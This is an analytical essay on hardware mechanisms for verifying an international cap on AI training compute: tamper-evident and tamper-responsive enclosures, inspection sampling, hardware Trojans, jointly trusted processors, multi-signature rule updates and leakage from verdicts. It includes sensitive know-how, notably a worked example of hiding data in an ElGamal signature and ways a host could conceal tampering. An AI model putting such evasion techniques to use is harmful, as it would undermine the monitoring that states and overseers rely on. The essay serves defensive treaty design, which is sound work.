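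Under a treaty, TEE Anchor would have the same weakness as the operator certificates described earlier, because the host would be vouching for servers it was free to open.

The Proof of Cloud Alliance, which Sakurai describes as a costlier alternative, comes closer to what rival states need. Several independent organisations jointly run its registry of chips and their locations. Members can witness a machine in person or attach a tamper-evident radio tag, and a new entry needs a majority vote. But the registry can't keep the host away from the machine between visits, so the hardware also needs physical protection.

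### Seals, meshes and keys

The simplest protection is a seal that breaks visibly. Entrust's *Physical Security* describes the nShield Edge, a small device that stores cryptographic keys, as having hard epoxy around the circuit to resist tampering and a seal on the case that shows whether anyone has opened it. The epoxy would also show damage, but nobody can inspect it without breaking the seal. Accelerators would have the same problem, because an inspector can only use evidence of tampering that is visible from outside.

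Petrie and Aarne expect that data centres could fairly easily adapt the seals and round-the-clock cameras used in nuclear monitoring. They estimate that adapting existing methods would take 2 to 10 person-years. Researchers have reportedly defeated some Cold War seals, but defeating the seals on a large share of a data centre's accelerators undetected would be much harder. Scher and Thiergart rate tamper-evident chips as highly feasible within one to five years.

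A tamper-responsive enclosure responds as soon as someone breaks in. A fine conducting track winds through its walls, and a circuit constantly measures the track's electrical properties. A drill that cuts or disturbs the track changes the measurement. Other sensors can detect lasers, radiation, abnormal voltage and sudden temperature changes. The sensors need a battery because the host could otherwise switch off the power before opening the enclosure.

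Designers could also derive the signing key from the enclosure. Manufacturing variations make every mesh slightly different, and the device can compute a key by measuring those differences, a technique called a physically unclonable function (PUF). Opening the enclosure damages the mesh, so the device can no longer compute the key or sign a verdict. This works without a battery, but generating the key may take seconds, while some attacks require a response within milliseconds. Petrie and Aarne would therefore combine it with active sensors.

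Once an enclosure detects an intrusion, it can erase its secrets or disable the accelerator. Erasing the signing key prevents a forged pass, but the accelerator still works. The verifier also has to learn about the intrusion, so Petrie and Aarne suggest that each device regularly send an "all OK" signal and that inspectors investigate any devices that stop sending it.

To disable an accelerator, designers could add capacitors that send a destructive surge through it. They could fit these to existing models. They could also spread thousands or millions of antifuses (connections that close permanently under high voltage) through the chip, so that triggering them makes it useless, but this requires a new chip design. A more experimental idea is to put a material on the chip that burns intensely when a small electrical pulse ignites it.

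A gentler method is to encrypt the accelerator's firmware with the enclosure's key, so that the chip can't run after tampering. But one unencrypted copy of the firmware would let the host run all its accelerators after tampering, and a single employee of the manufacturer could leak that copy.

### Heat, repairs and false alarms

An Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, which has to leave the enclosure. A protective layer between the chip and its cooling plate has to be very thin and conduct heat well. If the enclosure surrounds both the chip and the plate, air or liquid has to pass through its wall. Petrie and Aarne suggest letting air in through metallised foam that blocks any straight path for a tool, with radio sensors to detect changes in the foam's shape. A liquid-cooled unit could keep its coolant in a closed loop and pass the heat to a second loop at the wall.

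Repairs are a problem because an enclosure is most secure if nobody ever opens it. In Meta's Llama 3 run, confirmed hardware faults caused 78% of the unexpected interruptions. A large enclosure is easier to design, since it can follow the standard dimensions of a server or rack, but is more likely to contain a broken part. If each accelerator had a 3% chance of failing in a year, at least one would fail in 22% of enclosures with eight accelerators and in 89% of those with 72.

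The operator could install spare accelerators and leave broken ones in place. This is easier in a rack where every accelerator connects to central switches than in Google's grid layout, where one failure disrupts the routes between the others. An attacker who breaks into a larger enclosure also gets more accelerators.

False alarms limit how drastic the response to a detected intrusion can be. If each of 100,000 enclosures falsely detected an intrusion once in a thousand years on average, about 100 would do so every year. With eight accelerators in each, automatic destruction would destroy about 800 of the host's accelerators a year. With seals alone, inspectors would have about 100 false alarms a year to explain, and the host could hide a real break-in among them. The host could also disguise tampering as maintenance, so the treaty would need rules about who may open an enclosure and who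 must watch.

### What a FIPS 140 level 4 rating shows

FIPS 140 is an American standard for devices that protect cryptographic keys, and level 4 is its highest rating. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices with that rating, made by IBM and Private Machines. The rating is good evidence that tamper-responsive enclosures can work in commercial products. No one has publicly broken these four devices, though researchers broke an older IBM model.

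This evidence doesn't show that an enclosure would withstand attack by a state's laboratory, or that the same protection would work around a hot accelerator with hundreds of gigabytes of data passing through the enclosure's wall every second. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably compromise even the best current enclosures, though they find the cost per device hard to estimate.

The makers of the certified devices publish little about their defences, and Petrie and Aarne suspect that these defences rely partly on secrecy. A treaty design could not rely on secrecy, because it would be open to both sides. The start-up TamperSec is developing enclosures for AI hardware. In a job advertisement for the company, jonathan h claims that the product prevents even nanometre-scale changes to a chip.

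### Is evidence of tampering enough?

Ansari and Baker et al. both think tamper evidence can be enough. Baker et al. require that nobody can secretly disable the secure startup process on which the verdict depends. If the chip only records tampering, they would add random inspections. They regard tamper-proof hardware as useful but optional. The model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which has no power to stop a state from diverting nuclear material but tries to make sure others find out if one does. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* notes that the agency increasingly supplements its inspections with round-the-clock surveillance.

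Petrie and Aarne agree as long as the hardware only reports on past use, because a covert adversary has to keep many people quiet. Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests involved dozens of employees, and Petrie and Aarne think a state might use hundreds of specialists. They ask for a tamper-responsive enclosure only if the treaty also includes promises about future use. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about which promises a treaty should include.

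Petrie and Aarne add that security doesn't need to be perfect if it makes cheating not worthwhile. Their example is the Biological Weapons Convention, which they say made secret violations less worthwhile through surprise inspections. This is a poor example, because the convention has no routine inspections and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme for years after joining. A treaty that relies on tamper evidence needs inspectors with the right to examine the hardware.

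Ansari accepts tamper evidence mainly because even a state could hardly physically alter thousands of chips one by one. That is persuasive for licences, which each chip enforces separately, but less so for verdicts. In the flexHEG design, one guarantee processor can merge the FLOP logs of many accelerators and sign for the total, so a host that controlled that processor might need to open only one enclosure. The verifier could guard against this by comparing the signed total with counters on the other accelerators.

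Inspecting seals also won't reveal an attack that leaves the enclosure closed, such as one that exploits a flaw in the guarantee processor's firmware. The same exploit could work on every device at once.

### Inspecting 300 enclosures

Suppose the host has 100,000 enclosures and has secretly opened 1% of them. If tampering is always visible, an inspector who examines 300 at random will find at least one opened enclosure with probability 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. In general,

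probability of detection = 1 − (1 − s × v)^n

where s is the share of enclosures that the host has opened, v the chance that an inspector notices an opened one, and n the number inspected. The table shows the results for 300 inspections.

| Chance of noticing an opened enclosure | 1% opened | 0.1% opened |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 26% |
| 50% | 78% | 14% |
| 10% | 26% | 3% |

If inspectors notice only half of the opened enclosures they examine, the probability of detection falls from 95% to 78%, and they would have to examine about 600 enclosures to bring it back to 95%. This assumes that they have a separate chance of noticing each opened enclosure. But the 50% could instead mean that the host has an even chance of having found a way to open enclosures without leaving a trace. The probability of detection would then be about 48%, and it could not exceed 50% even if inspectors examined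 all 100,000. Testing the seals against skilled attackers before the treaty relies on them may therefore help more than hiring more inspectors.

The example also assumes that the host can't influence the sample. The verifier has to choose the enclosures, and the host must not learn the choice in time to replace any of them. Petrie and Aarne warn that a cheating developer might report a few opened devices as lost. If the treaty let a host write off 1% of its stock each year without returning the units, the host could write off all 1,000 opened enclosures before the inspectors arrived.

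How much 1% matters depends on the cap. With one H100 per enclosure running at the rate assumed earlier, the thousand opened units would reach 10^24 FLOP in 29 days and 10^25 in about 290. Gloria Z similarly calculates that 1% of the capacity of a data centre with 10,000 faster chips would reach 10^24 in about 100 days. Annual inspections might find the larger run before it finished, but the smaller one would finish long before the next visit.

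### If the host breaks the rules openly

A host that openly violates the treaty can expel the inspectors, break every seal and keep its accelerators. With ten thousand H100s, it could then complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in 29 days. Tamper evidence is therefore enough in this case only if other states can stop or deter the host within about a month.

Tamper-responsive enclosures would slow the host down. If half of its attempts to open an enclosure destroyed the accelerator inside, the host would have to try 20,000 single-chip enclosures to get 10,000 working chips. Petrie and Aarne warn that a state might assign thousands of experts to the task, and that the outcome would depend on the success rate, the equipment available and the time needed for each device.

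The host could also develop its tampering method in secret. It might need only ten enclosures to do so, and 300 random inspections among 100,000 enclosures would have about a 3% chance of finding one of them. The slowest part of the work could already be finished by the time the host broke the treaty openly.

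## Can two rival states trust the same chip?

Seals and tamper sensors protect a chip only after delivery, so they can't stop someone from building a flaw into it earlier. The verifier fears a hidden flaw that makes the chip pass a run that broke the cap. The host fears a hidden function that copies its models to a foreign intelligence agency or switches off its accelerators during a crisis. Petrie and Aarne list protection against each danger as a separate design requirement.

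If the guarantee processor is made in the host's country, the verifier has to worry about false passes. If it is made in the verifier's country, the host has to worry about spying and sabotage. Both states might trust a maker in a third country, but only if each believes that the other has not bribed or infiltrated it.

### China's questions to Nvidia

On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor security risks" in the H20, a slower accelerator designed to meet American export limits. According to TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025), the regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips, and statements by American AI experts that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. The regulator's statement, as quoted in the article,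 contains no technical evidence.

A social media account with reported ties to China's state broadcaster claimed that hardware backdoors could be used to shut down Nvidia's H20 chip remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips contained any backdoor, according to *Nvidia phản bác cáo buộc bảo mật từ Trung Quốc*, an article on the Vietnamese trade site dientuungdung.vn.

Nvidia's denial couldn't settle whether the H20 had a backdoor, because a company would deny one whether or not it had built it. In September 2025, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* explained how to build licence-checking circuits from standard components. The published design shows that such a circuit is plausible, but it isn't evidence that any H20 contains one.

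It is hard to tell how much this fear affects what China buys. In January 2026, China restricted imports of the more powerful H200 to special cases such as university research. BGR's *China Is Cracking Down On Nvidia Graphics Cards (For Good Reasons)* (2026), which draws on Reuters, lists security concerns, support for Chinese chipmakers and bargaining over trade as possible motives. Later that year, Nvidia was still selling only small numbers of H200s to China, partly because Beijing was slow to approve purchases, according to a New York Times investigation in The Business Times' *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026).

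Some Chinese buyers want the chips anyway. Reuters found 26 records of Chinese universities buying or renting restricted Nvidia computing power, including one university with military ties that bought two H200s. Reuters also reported that members of both parties in Congress were still calling for chip tracking, one of the regulator's original complaints (Cybernews, *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*).

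### The red light and the green light

On-chip verdicts apply the same idea as the information barriers that weapons laboratories developed for nuclear inspections. To confirm that a sealed container holds a warhead, an inspector needs to measure its radiation, but a detailed measurement would reveal secrets about the weapon's design. An information barrier is a closed box that takes the measurement, compares it with agreed limits and shows only a red or green light.

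The inspector needs authentication, which means establishing that a green light comes from a genuine measurement and not from a hidden switch. The host needs certification, which means establishing that the box can't store, transmit or display anything secret. Each requirement makes the other harder to meet. The inspector would like to take the box home afterwards and dismantle it, but by then it may contain secrets, so the host won't let it go. The host would prefer to supply the box, but then the inspector has to trust the host's electronics.

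From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on inspection equipment that would have checked a few simple attributes, such as whether plutonium was weapons-grade and whether its mass exceeded an agreed amount. Russian scientists demonstrated a prototype in 2009. Britain and Norway built another together, which gave Norway, a state without nuclear weapons, a part in the design. Researchers at Princeton based theirs on a 1970s processor because nobody then could have designed it to cheat a future warhead inspection.

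No arms control treaty has yet used an information barrier to confirm a warhead. The remaining difficulty is convincing both sides that the same electronics contain nothing extra. This would be harder with a guarantee processor than with a warhead monitor, which is a simple device that runs for minutes while both sides watch. A guarantee processor would run for years in the host's building and would have to keep up with an accelerator, which a 1970s processor can't do.

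### What someone could hide in a chip

A hardware Trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuits. Factory tests check that a chip does what its designers intended, but they are much worse at detecting anything else it does. A Trojan can stay dormant until a particular event triggers it, such as a certain number appearing in the incoming data.

*Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026) explains that the industry's structure makes this worse, because most companies that design chips no longer own advanced factories. They send the layout to a separate company, the foundry, and have to trust what comes back. If the chip has been tampered with, software updates may be unable to repair it. Ansari considers this kind of tampering a more serious threat from states than attacks on individual chips, because one backdoor added during design, manufacturing or packaging can spread to a whole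 production run.

Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, reviewed the countermeasures and found that no single technique gives sufficient protection. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, whose own design avoids jointly trusted processors, list some of the attacks in that review:

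- malicious circuit blocks that a designer buys from an outside supplier;
- changes to the dopants, the impurities that determine how a transistor behaves;
- the substitution of one piece of silicon for another during packaging.

Ilhan and colleagues recommend combining several defences, with the strictest checks on the most critical chips and neutral organisations to carry them out. That suits the flexHEG design, in which the small guarantee processor would need far more scrutiny than the accelerator beside it.

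### Designs that both sides can read

If the guarantee processor's design is open, engineers from both states can study it before it is made. Aarne and Petrie point to existing open projects that could supply parts, including OpenTitan and Caliptra (designs for a root of trust) and seL4 (the core of an operating system). They expect commercial security chips to be less suitable, because manufacturers rush them to market and design them for less dangerous attackers.

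Reading a design doesn't always reveal a weakness that someone put there deliberately. Aarne and Petrie cite speculation that the US National Security Agency planted subtle flaws in two encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. The DES case shows how hard it is to judge such choices from outside. The agency had influenced some unexplained tables of numbers in the cipher, and more than a decade passed before public researchers learned that these tables protected it against an attack they had not known about. (The agency had also pushed for a shorter key, which did weaken it.)

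The proposed remedy is for engineers from the rival states to design the most sensitive parts together and justify every choice to each other. This would take longer than adapting an existing product. Joint design matters most for the secure enclosure, because engineers can mathematically prove some properties of software and circuit logic but have no comparable method for a physical barrier.

Alternatively, each bloc could build the enclosures for the other's accelerators. Each would then have a strong incentive to make them hard to open. Aarne and Petrie don't think this would work for the guarantee processor, because a bloc could build a flaw into its rival's processors that restricted the rival's accelerators.

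### Cutting open a random sample

An open design doesn't show what the foundry made. Inspectors could check this by picking finished chips at random, taking detailed images of their circuits and comparing the images with the design. The process can destroy the chip, so they can examine only a sample.

Neither state should control which chips are selected. They could use a coin-flip protocol like the one Cankaya and colleagues propose for another purpose. Each state chooses a secret number and sends the other a commitment to it, such as a hash, so that neither can change its number after seeing the other's. Both then reveal their numbers and combine them to select the chips.

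Aarne and Petrie suggest testing about one device in a thousand. By the same kind of calculation as for opened enclosures, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one bad chip if there were 1,000 bad chips, 10% if there were 100, and 1% if there were 10. Imaging is expensive, so Aarne and Petrie would allow inspectors to image only some of the sampled chips. If they imaged one in ten, the chance of imaging at least one of 1,000 bad chips would fall to about 10%.

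Sampling therefore works best against a Trojan in the whole production run, because every chip in the sample would contain it. The inspectors would still have to recognise it in the images, and a dopant change may not alter the visible wiring. Sampling is weak when only a few chips have been altered, and Aarne and Petrie warn that someone trying to smuggle out a powerful model might need to compromise only one device.

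They would therefore also assign chips at random to testing laboratories and to customers. An attacker who got a hundred bad chips through the factory couldn't predict who would test them or where they would end up. Representatives of each bloc would be present in the factory, and its machines couldn't produce any other design without the treaty body's permission. Researchers could obtain random samples to attack. Aarne and Petrie think even an imperfect version would make the factory harder to attack than the devices in use. That seems plausible if both states really have access to the factory, but nobody has tried this at an advanced foundry.

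Other tests leave the chip intact. *ChipletQuake* (2025) describes sensors on one piece of silicon that check the electrical properties of its neighbours in the same package, which can reveal a Trojan even while it is dormant. The verifier has to compare the readings with signatures recorded earlier from the finished hardware. If the foundry had put the Trojan in every chip, including the ones that provided the signatures, the readings would match and the test would miss it.

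### Chips that take shape after delivery

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip with a regular grid of circuits that its user connects by loading a configuration file. Petrie and Aarne suggest using FPGAs for some or all of the guarantee processor's work. Auditors could read the file, and an extra circuit might be easier to notice in the regular grid. The parties could also switch between configurations that do the same job, so someone planting a Trojan at the foundry wouldn't know where each function would be.

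But an FPGA has fixed circuits too, including those that load the file, and a Trojan there could alter the check as it loads. A host that managed to replace the file would also replace the check. FPGAs are also slower than chips designed for one task, so they could recompute less of the accelerator's work.

### Several processors that vote

Each state could instead trust only its own processor. Aarne and Petrie describe a design for two blocs in which each bloc makes its own version of the guarantee processor. Both versions run the same check, and the device locks down if their outputs differ. The host's processor can't issue a false pass alone, and the verifier's can't send secret messages in its output, because the other processor's output wouldn't match. A state outside both blocs could trust the result if it believed the two weren't colluding.

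The weakness is that either bloc can cause a disagreement. The verifier could make its processor give a wrong answer and so lock the host's accelerators, which is what the host fears. If the hardware only reports, the host would lose its passing verdict but could keep using its accelerators.

Petrie and Aarne also suggest having three processors take a majority vote. The table compares these arrangements, assuming that each processor has an independent 10% chance of being corrupt and that corrupt processors work together.

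| Arrangement | Chance that a false pass is possible | Chance that someone can block a true pass |
|---|---|---|
| One processor | 10% | 10% |
| Two, both must agree | 1% | 19% |
| Three, two must agree | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Three, all must agree | 0.1% | 27% |

Requiring all the processors to agree protects the verifier but leaves the host worse off, while requiring a majority of three helps both. However, if two rivals each supply one processor, the maker of the third has the deciding vote, and both rivals will try to influence that maker.

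The 10% chances are also unlikely to be independent. If all three makers used the same foundry and it had a 5% chance of being corrupt, adding processors could not reduce the overall risk below 5%. Even uncompromised processors would all compute the same wrong total if they received the same false measurements. The circuit that compares their outputs also needs protection, perhaps inside nested enclosures built by different blocs.

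Mavroudis, Cvrcek and colleagues (2017) built a related system for protecting keys, described in *A Touch of Evil*. It has 120 security chips on one board, divided into groups. Each chip in a group generates its own share of a private key, and the complete key never exists in one place. The chips in a group sign messages together, so one uncompromised chip is enough to prevent the others from recovering the key or signing without it. Sharing the work slowed signing and decryption by less than 1%.

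The prototype handles only cryptographic operations. It could protect the key that signs verdicts, but it doesn't show that processors from rival makers can check an AI workload together. It also relies on trustworthy software and an operator who chooses the chips, but two rival states may have no operator they both trust. A malicious chip can still stop working and prevent its group from signing.

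### Who may change the rule?

Even a chip with no hidden functions could harm the host if other states were able to rewrite its rule. A treaty could therefore require signatures from at least k of n approvers for any change. In a version based on the design by Aarne and Petrie, an update would work as follows:

1. The parties write the new treaty policy as a file with a version number and an expiry date.
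2. Each approver examines the file and, if it agrees, signs it with its private key.
3. The host loads the file and the signatures into its guarantee processors.
4. Each processor checks the signatures against the approvers' public keys, which the manufacturer installed during assembly.
5. If at least k approvers have signed and the version is newer than the current one, the processor installs the file. Otherwise it keeps the old policy.

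Suppose the approvers are the United States, China, the European Union, India and a bloc of smaller states, and four of the five must sign. Someone proposes lowering the cap from 10^26 to 3 × 10^25 FLOP. China refuses and the other four sign, so the new cap applies to Chinese accelerators too. If India had also refused, the old cap would have stayed. In general, it takes n − k + 1 refusals to block a change. (Aarne and Petrie write n − k, which is one too few.)

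| Signatures required out of five | Refusals that block a change | Stolen keys that could impose one | Can four approvers overrule the fifth? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | Yes |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | No |

If four of five approvers were enough to pass a rule, they could slow down a type of chip used mainly by the fifth, or threaten to do so unless the fifth shared its technology. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto for this reason, and their basic design requires every approver to sign. The approver least worried about AI risks would then decide how strict the rules could be. Aarne and Petrie would like the hardware to reject unfair rules automatically, but acknowledge that it is hard to define unfairness precisely enough for a machine.

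If every update expires after, say, three months and the approvers can't agree on the next one, all the accelerators lock down. One approver could use the deadline to extract concessions. Worse, an approver that had secretly learned to bypass the controls on its own chips could refuse to sign and shut down everyone else's. Aarne and Petrie would therefore let a smaller number of approvers, perhaps a majority, extend the current rule.

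Extending old rules creates another opportunity to cheat. If an extension needed only one signature, a state could publicly approve a stricter rule and secretly extend the old one for some of its own data centres. Requiring a majority makes this harder, but in a group of three approvers, any two could refuse an extension and make demands of the third. Attestation could show which version of the rule each chip is running, though a state might claim to have lost the chips it was hiding.

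**Stolen and lost keys.** A thief needs k keys to impose a new rule, but can keep an old rule in force with only the number needed to approve an extension. Each approver could divide its key among several chips, as in the system that Mavroudis and colleagues built. Aarne and Petrie suggest storing the key in a guarantee processor that numbers everything it signs, so that an approver couldn't secretly sign two conflicting versions. They leave the details to future research. If every approver must sign, losing one key would block all changes, so the treaty would need a procedure for replacing lost keys.

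To limit the damage from all these failures, a device could fall back on a permanent baseline rule when its current rule expires. The baseline might allow any work on small clusters with slow connections, and perhaps inference on models the parties had already approved. A hostile coalition then couldn't completely shut down a country's accelerators. But Aarne and Petrie think this would be very difficult to build into early versions, and they doubt that a major state would accept losing the ability to do frontier research indefinitely.

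## What can a stream of pass or fail answers reveal?

Even if both states trusted the chip, the host would have to consider what a rival could learn from the verdicts. A single pass or fail verdict carries at most one bit of information, and usually far less. If the verifier was already 99.9% sure of a pass, the verdict carries about 0.01 bits on average. But a treaty would need verdicts from many chips over many years, and the verifier could keep them all.

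The verifier also sees when each verdict arrives, which chips sent one and which sent nothing. Petrie and Aarne's 25 design requirements for a flexHEG include confidential communication and the absence of surveillance backdoors, but none concerns what the number or timing of verdicts would reveal.

### Measuring a run with four questions

The following example is hypothetical, and its figures don't come from any published proposal. Suppose the verifier knows that a run took between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP, and can choose the cap that the guarantee processor applies to it. The quickest method is to set the cap halfway between the exponents of the remaining range. If the true total is 3 × 10^25, the answers would be:

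| Question | Cap (FLOP) | Verdict | Range that remains (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 × 10^25 | Pass | 10^24 to 3.2 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 5.6 × 10^24 | Fail | 5.6 × 10^24 to 3.2 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 1.3 × 10^25 | Fail | 1.3 × 10^25 to 3.2 × 10^25 |
| 4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Fail | 2.1 × 10^25 to 3.2 × 10^25 |

The top of the final range is about 1.5 times the bottom. In general, the number of questions needed to place a total within a factor of r is

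n = log2(log(U ÷ L) ÷ log(r)), rounded up,

where L and U are the ends of the original range. For a factor of two this gives 3.3, so four questions are enough. Ten would place the total within 1%.

A rival could combine that total with other information. If it learned elsewhere that the host trained on 15 trillion tokens, it could use the formula C ≈ 6 × P × D to estimate that the model has between 230 and 350 billion weights.

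In the flexHEG design, the verifier couldn't change the cap on its own, because other approvers would have to sign the new policy. But legitimate changes can still give the verifier more answers about the same run. This would happen if the parties lowered the cap every year and checked old models against each new cap, or if they ran improved classifiers over old logs.

Even a fixed threshold can reveal a lot if the host may lawfully cross it. An article in the security policy outlet War on the Rocks considers an agreement that would require the United States and China to declare runs above a threshold. If a verifier knew that a run began on 1 March and crossed 10^25 FLOP on 30 March, it could work out that the cluster was about as fast as ten thousand H100s.

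A verifier can also learn from any hashes attached to a verdict by hashing its own guesses and looking for a match. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one Bitcoin-mining chip could try 5 × 10^20 guesses in a month, enough to recover any hashed text of three tokens, or about six if the text is predictable. A training dataset is far too long to guess, but a verifier could hash every public dataset and see whether the host had used one. The host could prevent this by adding a secret random number to the data before hashing.

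### One verdict or 100,000

Suppose a site has 100,000 chips and the treaty requires weekly verdicts. The guarantee processors could send a separate verdict for each chip or combine them into one for the whole site.

| | Separate verdicts | Combined verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in a year | 5.2 million | 52 |
| Most that a week's passes and fails can reveal | 100,000 bits | 1 bit |
| Broken chips | About 336 drop out each week, and the verifier sees which | Hidden, unless too many are missing |
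| Effect of a mistaken fail | One chip is in question | The whole site is in question |

The figure of 336 comes from Cankaya and colleagues' estimate of one unexpected hardware failure every 50,000 GPU-hours, which they base on Meta's Llama 3 training run. With separate verdicts, the verifier could learn how often the host's chips break and how quickly it repairs them. It could also see which chips drop out and return together, and infer that they belong to the same cluster.

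A combined verdict hides all of this, but makes errors more serious. If each of the 100,000 chips had a one-in-a-million chance of wrongly failing each week, the site would fail in about 9.5% of weeks, or about five times a year, and the verifier would not know which chip to examine. With separate verdicts, the same error rate would cast doubt on about five individual chips a year.

The combined verdict would also have to allow for broken chips, or the site would never pass. If it allowed up to 0.5% of chips to be missing, a host could withdraw 500 working chips and report them as faulty. At the H100 rate assumed earlier, those chips would perform 10^24 FLOP in 58 days.

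### When a run begins, pauses or fails

The time when an answer arrives can carry more information than the answer itself. A week has 10,080 minutes, so a verdict that may arrive in any of them can convey about 13 bits through its timing and one bit through its content.

Several steps in the flexHEG design can reveal information through their timing, including restarting the accelerators, getting approval for a cluster and certifying a saved file of weights. A verifier who could see these events as they happened might see approval for a cluster of 50,000 chips on 3 May, followed by a certificate every six hours. If the certificates stopped on 20 May and the chips restarted four days later, the verifier could reasonably infer that a large run had begun, failed and resumed from saved weights.

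A record of pass or fail answers would show a company's competitors how often it trains new models and when the next one is likely to appear. News of a failed run could help a rival win customers or recruit staff. War on the Rocks warns that a series of attestations might reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments even if each attestation covered many chips.

Armed forces have other concerns. According to War on the Rocks, monitoring could show how quickly a state can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which facilities support national-security work. Patterns of outages might reveal how reliable its computing is. A rival could compare the verdicts with satellite images, power use, hiring and publications, and reanalyse the stored records years later with better AI. These inferences are plausible, but nobody has tested how much a verifier could learn from real verdicts,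 because none exist.

Missing verdicts can also be informative. If a host forwards passes but withholds fails, the verifier can treat a missing verdict as a probable fail. But verdicts would also be missing if the host switched chips to secret but permitted military work outside the agreed checks, and the host might have to explain the gap.

### Hidden data in a signature

The leaks described so far come from a device that works as intended. A rigged device could also leak secrets by hiding them in a verdict that looks normal.

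The idea that a signed reply can hide a message comes from Cold War arms control. In *The history of subliminal channels* (1998), Gustavus Simmons recounts that in 1978 the United States was considering a way to let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. Each reply would carry a digital signature that the Soviet Union could check and the United States could not forge. Simmons, who worked at Sandia National Laboratories, realised that the signatures could contain hidden messages. Ten hidden bits in each reply would have been enough to identify the silo.

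ScienceBlogs' *revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018) links the plan to the SALT II treaty and a limit of 100 missiles, but reports a reader's objection that SALT II required no such cut in Minuteman missiles. The SALT II detail is doubtful, but the connection to treaty verification is sound. In *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (1985), Simmons writes that the problem first arose in schemes for checking compliance with treaties, including a nuclear test ban. Ross Anderson gives the same origin in *Stretching the Limits of Steganography*, where he describes sensors that the two sides would place in each other's nuclear facilities to report the number of missiles but not their location.

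Simmons called this a subliminal channel. It exists whenever a message has more than one valid signature, because the choice between them can carry data. With two valid signatures, the device can send the first to mean 0 and the second to mean 1. The host checks the signature, finds the expected message and sees nothing wrong.

Many signature schemes need a new random number for every message, so the device can produce a huge number of different valid signatures for the same verdict. Simmons showed how to use the choice of signature in the ElGamal scheme to smuggle out information. The scheme works with remainders after division. Real versions use enormous numbers, but this example uses small ones. The public prime is 23, the public base is 5 and the device's secret key is 3. The verdict is the number 10, and the number to be smuggled out is 7.

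1. The device should pick a random number r. It uses r = 7 instead.
2. It calculates x = 5^7, which leaves a remainder of 17 when divided by 23.
3. It finds the y for which 3 × 17 + 7 × y leaves the same remainder as 10 when divided by 22. The answer is y = 13.
4. It sends the verdict with the signature (17, 13), which passes the normal check.
5. A receiver who knows the secret key solves the same equation for r and gets 7.

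Detecting the hidden number without the secret key is as hard as breaking the signature scheme. The receiver needs that key, so the main risk is a manufacturer that secretly kept a copy. Such a manufacturer could also forge verdicts. But a device can leak smaller amounts of data without sharing its key. It can try random numbers until the first eight bits of the signature match the data to be leaked, which takes 256 attempts on average.

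According to Simmons, the most popular signature schemes by 1998 could hide a couple of hundred bits in each signature. At 200 bits per signature, weekly verdicts from 100,000 chips could carry 2.5 megabytes a week, while a single combined verdict could carry 25 bytes. Even with separate verdicts, leaking the 810 gigabytes of Llama 3.1's weights would take more than 6,000 years. But a 256-bit encryption key would fit in two signatures, and a rival could use it to decrypt any copy of the weights encrypted with that key that it had obtained elsewhere.

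### Taking away the device's choice

One defence is to use a signature scheme that allows only one valid signature for each message. RSA, a widely used scheme, has this property if the treaty fixes how the device prepares the message for signing. Requiring the device to derive its "random" number from the message by a fixed rule isn't enough, because the host can't confirm that the device followed the rule without knowing the secret key.

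Alternatively, the device and the host can generate the random number together. In an ElGamal-type scheme, the device chooses a number a and sends the host 5^a, from which the host can't in practice recover a. The host then chooses b and sends it to the device, which must sign with r = a + b. The host can check that x equals 5^a × 5^b without learning r, which it could use to calculate the secret key. Cankaya and colleagues propose a similar coin-flip protocol for the random values in network traffic.

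A dishonest device could still fake a breakdown and start again whenever the agreed number didn't suit it. Sending eight bits this way would take about 256 attempts, which the host would probably notice. The timing of a breakdown can also carry data. Cankaya and colleagues examine the reverse danger, in which a host smuggles results out of a monitored cluster by faking hardware failures. They expect a cluster of 200,000 GPUs to have about 96 real failures a day, each of which could hide about 13 bits in the point at which a response breaks off, or roughly 1,000 bits a day in total. They suggest looking for suspicious failure rates, or adding false failures that outsiders can't distinguish from real ones.

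Every other part of the message also has to be predictable. The host should know the date, policy version and device number in advance, so that it can check them before forwarding the verdict. The chip could also hide data in the secret random numbers that protect hashes, so the host should supply or help to generate them. Some risk remains even then. *Subliminal Hash Channels* (Teseleanu, 2019) presents a general method of bypassing the leading countermeasures of the time.

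### What the safeguards cost

The parties could limit ordinary leaks in several ways, most of which make the verdicts less useful.

| Safeguard | What it hides | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule, with an answer due even when chips are idle | When runs start, pause and fail | A violation may go unreported until the next date |
| Combined verdicts | Which chips are broken or work together | A fail doesn't show where the problem is |
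| Delayed release | What the host is doing now | The verifier has less time to respond |
| Limits on questions and policy changes | The exact size of a run | The verifier can't apply better checks to old runs |
| Constant-time checks | How large or complex a workload is | Every check takes as long as the slowest |
| Added noise | Exact counts and times | Some answers are wrong |

A fixed schedule probably offers the best trade-off, because it removes the 13 bits of timing information and has few drawbacks. Cankaya and colleagues would apply the same principle to hashes that leave a data centre.

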